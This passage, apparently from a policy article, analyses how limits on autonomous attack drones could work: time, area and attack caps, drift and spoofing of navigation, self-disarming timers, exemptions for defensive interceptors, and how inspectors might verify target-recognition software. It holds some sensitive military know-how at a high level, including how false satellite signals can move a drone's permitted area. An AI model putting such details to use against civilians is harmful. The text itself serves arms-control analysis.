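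The area depends heavily on how old the information is. A truck doing 40 km/h can be anywhere within 2 km of its last known position after three minutes, a circle of about 13 square kilometres. After 15 minutes the circle covers about 314 square kilometres. Suppose each square kilometre holds ten civilian vehicles and the software mistakes 1% of them for the target. If the drones search the whole circle, they make about one false detection after three minutes and 31 after 15. Roads narrow the search in practice, but a delay still widens it. Limits of this kind work well against a parked launcher or a radar, but badly against a convoy last seen 15 minutes ago.

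Limiting the number of attacks is simpler with one-way drones because each attacks only once, so launching 20 authorises up to 20 attacks. A bomber drone that drops several munitions needs a separate cap on its attacks.

A time limit is hard for an enemy to defeat because the drone can carry its own clock. An area limit is less secure because it depends on the drone's estimate of its position. If a drone has drifted 2 km after flying 100 km without satellite signals, a permitted box 2 km wide may be anywhere within a square 6 km wide. The commander then has to check nine times as much ground for civilians. False satellite signals can move the box even farther. Image-based navigation would reduce this error, so some kinds of autonomy make control before launch more reliable.

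The ICRC's condition that no civilians be present is the hardest to meet. It may hold on some stretches of the front and at sea. It doesn't hold at a petrol station in a city, and fuel tanks there aren't military by nature either, so a treaty with the ICRC's limits would have barred the Zaporizhzhia attack as the investigators describe it.

#### Disabling the drone when the link goes

A drone could also disable itself as soon as it loses contact. That would prevent unsupervised strikes, but any jammer that cut the link would then stop the drone. Armies that expect jamming are unlikely to accept this, and neither the ICRC nor the UN draft calls for it.

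A short timer is a more realistic compromise. The 1907 Hague convention on sea mines set a precedent by banning drifting mines unless they became harmless within an hour of the user losing control of them. An hour is far too long for a drone. One minute lets an FPV drone at 60 km/h finish the last kilometre, but a Geran-4 flies more than 8 km in that time, so the timer has to suit the drone's speed.

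The drone also needs a safe way to stop when its time runs out. Detonating over a town may do as much harm as striking the wrong target. It is better to disarm the warhead and let the drone fall, though the falling drone could still hurt people below (a Shahed weighs around 200 kg), and someone has to clear the explosive.

### Automatic weapons for defence

Some warships and armoured vehicles already carry guns or launchers that fire at incoming missiles automatically. The ICRC notes that human operators supervise almost all current autonomous weapons and can step in, and that most of these weapons are used where there are no civilians.

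An interceptor drone that picks its own target could meet most of the ICRC's limits without any exemption. A target such as a Shahed is a weapon by nature. An interceptor with a range of 20 km and a speed of 350 km/h can cover that distance in under four minutes, so its range and flight time limit where and how long it operates better than most software could. The remaining difficulty is the risk to civilians, both in airliners outside Ukraine and on the ground where wreckage falls.

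Human supervision weakens in a mass attack, as it does in an offensive swarm. The crew of a gun that engages a drone every 10 seconds, as in the earlier saturation example, can hardly check each target, but they can watch the whole sky and stop the gun if a friendly aircraft enters the area.

The 2023 American directive exempted supervised systems of this kind from senior review when they defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or saturating attacks, provided they target equipment. The UN draft left open whether to exclude some systems. At the final session, however, the chair recorded that the group had considered but did not adopt definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function, and said that what matters is what a system is capable of doing.

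The chair's approach makes sense for drones. An interceptor is a fast drone with a camera and an explosive charge, and new software could direct it at trucks, so an exemption for anything its owner calls defensive would be easy to abuse. A safer exemption would cover only supervised weapons that attack objects in flight, over the defender's own territory, for a few minutes at a time.

### Could inspectors check the limits?

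Inspectors can count missiles or launchers, but the limits on an autonomous drone are mostly set in software, which its owner can change after the inspectors leave.

Testing a drone's behaviour would take a lot of work. If a recogniser makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, an inspector can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake. The results apply only to conditions like those tested, so snow, smoke or a different city would require more trials. They also apply to only one version of the software, and wartime developers try to update it quickly. The ICRC argues that any change affecting how a weapon selects or attacks targets needs a new legal review. At the current pace of updates, that could mean a review every few weeks.

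States may not allow such access anyway. On the last day of the UN talks, Türkiye accepted the experts' text on the understanding that it would not require anyone to share source code or training data. Other drone makers have the same commercial and military reasons to keep their software secret. Türkiye also said that references to human control shouldn't mean constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

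Wreckage gives outsiders some evidence, such as the missing antennas and readable code found at Zaporizhzhia. A treaty could build on this by requiring every autonomous drone to carry a receiver for a stop order. Outsiders could see from the wreckage if the receiver was missing, but finding one would not prove that the software would obey the order. They might not be able to check the software if the next drone's computer is encrypted.

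National investigators can do better than foreign inspectors. An army could keep a copy of the software and mission limits loaded into each drone, even though the drone destroys itself. If a strike went wrong, the army's own lawyers could check who had set the limits and whether the software had followed them, but only if the country was willing to investigate.

### Military objections and the replies

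Soldiers have good reason to object that limits on autonomy favour the side with more jammers. But even without a link, a force that accepts the limits can still send drones to fixed coordinates, lock on to a marked truck or let a swarm divide a list of targets. It gives up sending unsupervised drones to look for targets among civilians. That restriction matters for hunting convoys deep behind the front, though human planners directed Ukraine's campaign against Russian supply lines in the south.

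The other side may ignore the rules, and a treaty doesn't bind a country that hasn't joined it. Ukraine has a duty not to attack civilians whatever Russia does, but its willingness to accept further limits may depend on Russia's conduct. There is no public evidence so far that self-targeting drones win battles, but if they began to, pressure to drop those limits would grow quickly.

A third objection is that people make mistakes too, as American crews did when they used a laser to shoot down a border agency drone in Texas. Software might well become better than a tired pilot at telling a tank from a tractor. But a thousand drones with the same recogniser may all mistake the same kind of bus for a troop carrier, whereas a thousand pilots will make different mistakes. If the link is jammed, nobody can correct the drones until the next launch.

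The American and Russian governments object to a treaty for different reasons. Russia's argument that existing law is enough has some force, because the ICRC derives most of its proposed limits from that law. The ICRC replies that states disagree about what the law requires of autonomous weapons, and that written limits would settle the question for commanders and manufacturers. One example of the disagreement is the proposal to restrict targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC thinks existing rules come close to requiring this restriction, but the experts couldn't keep it in their draft.
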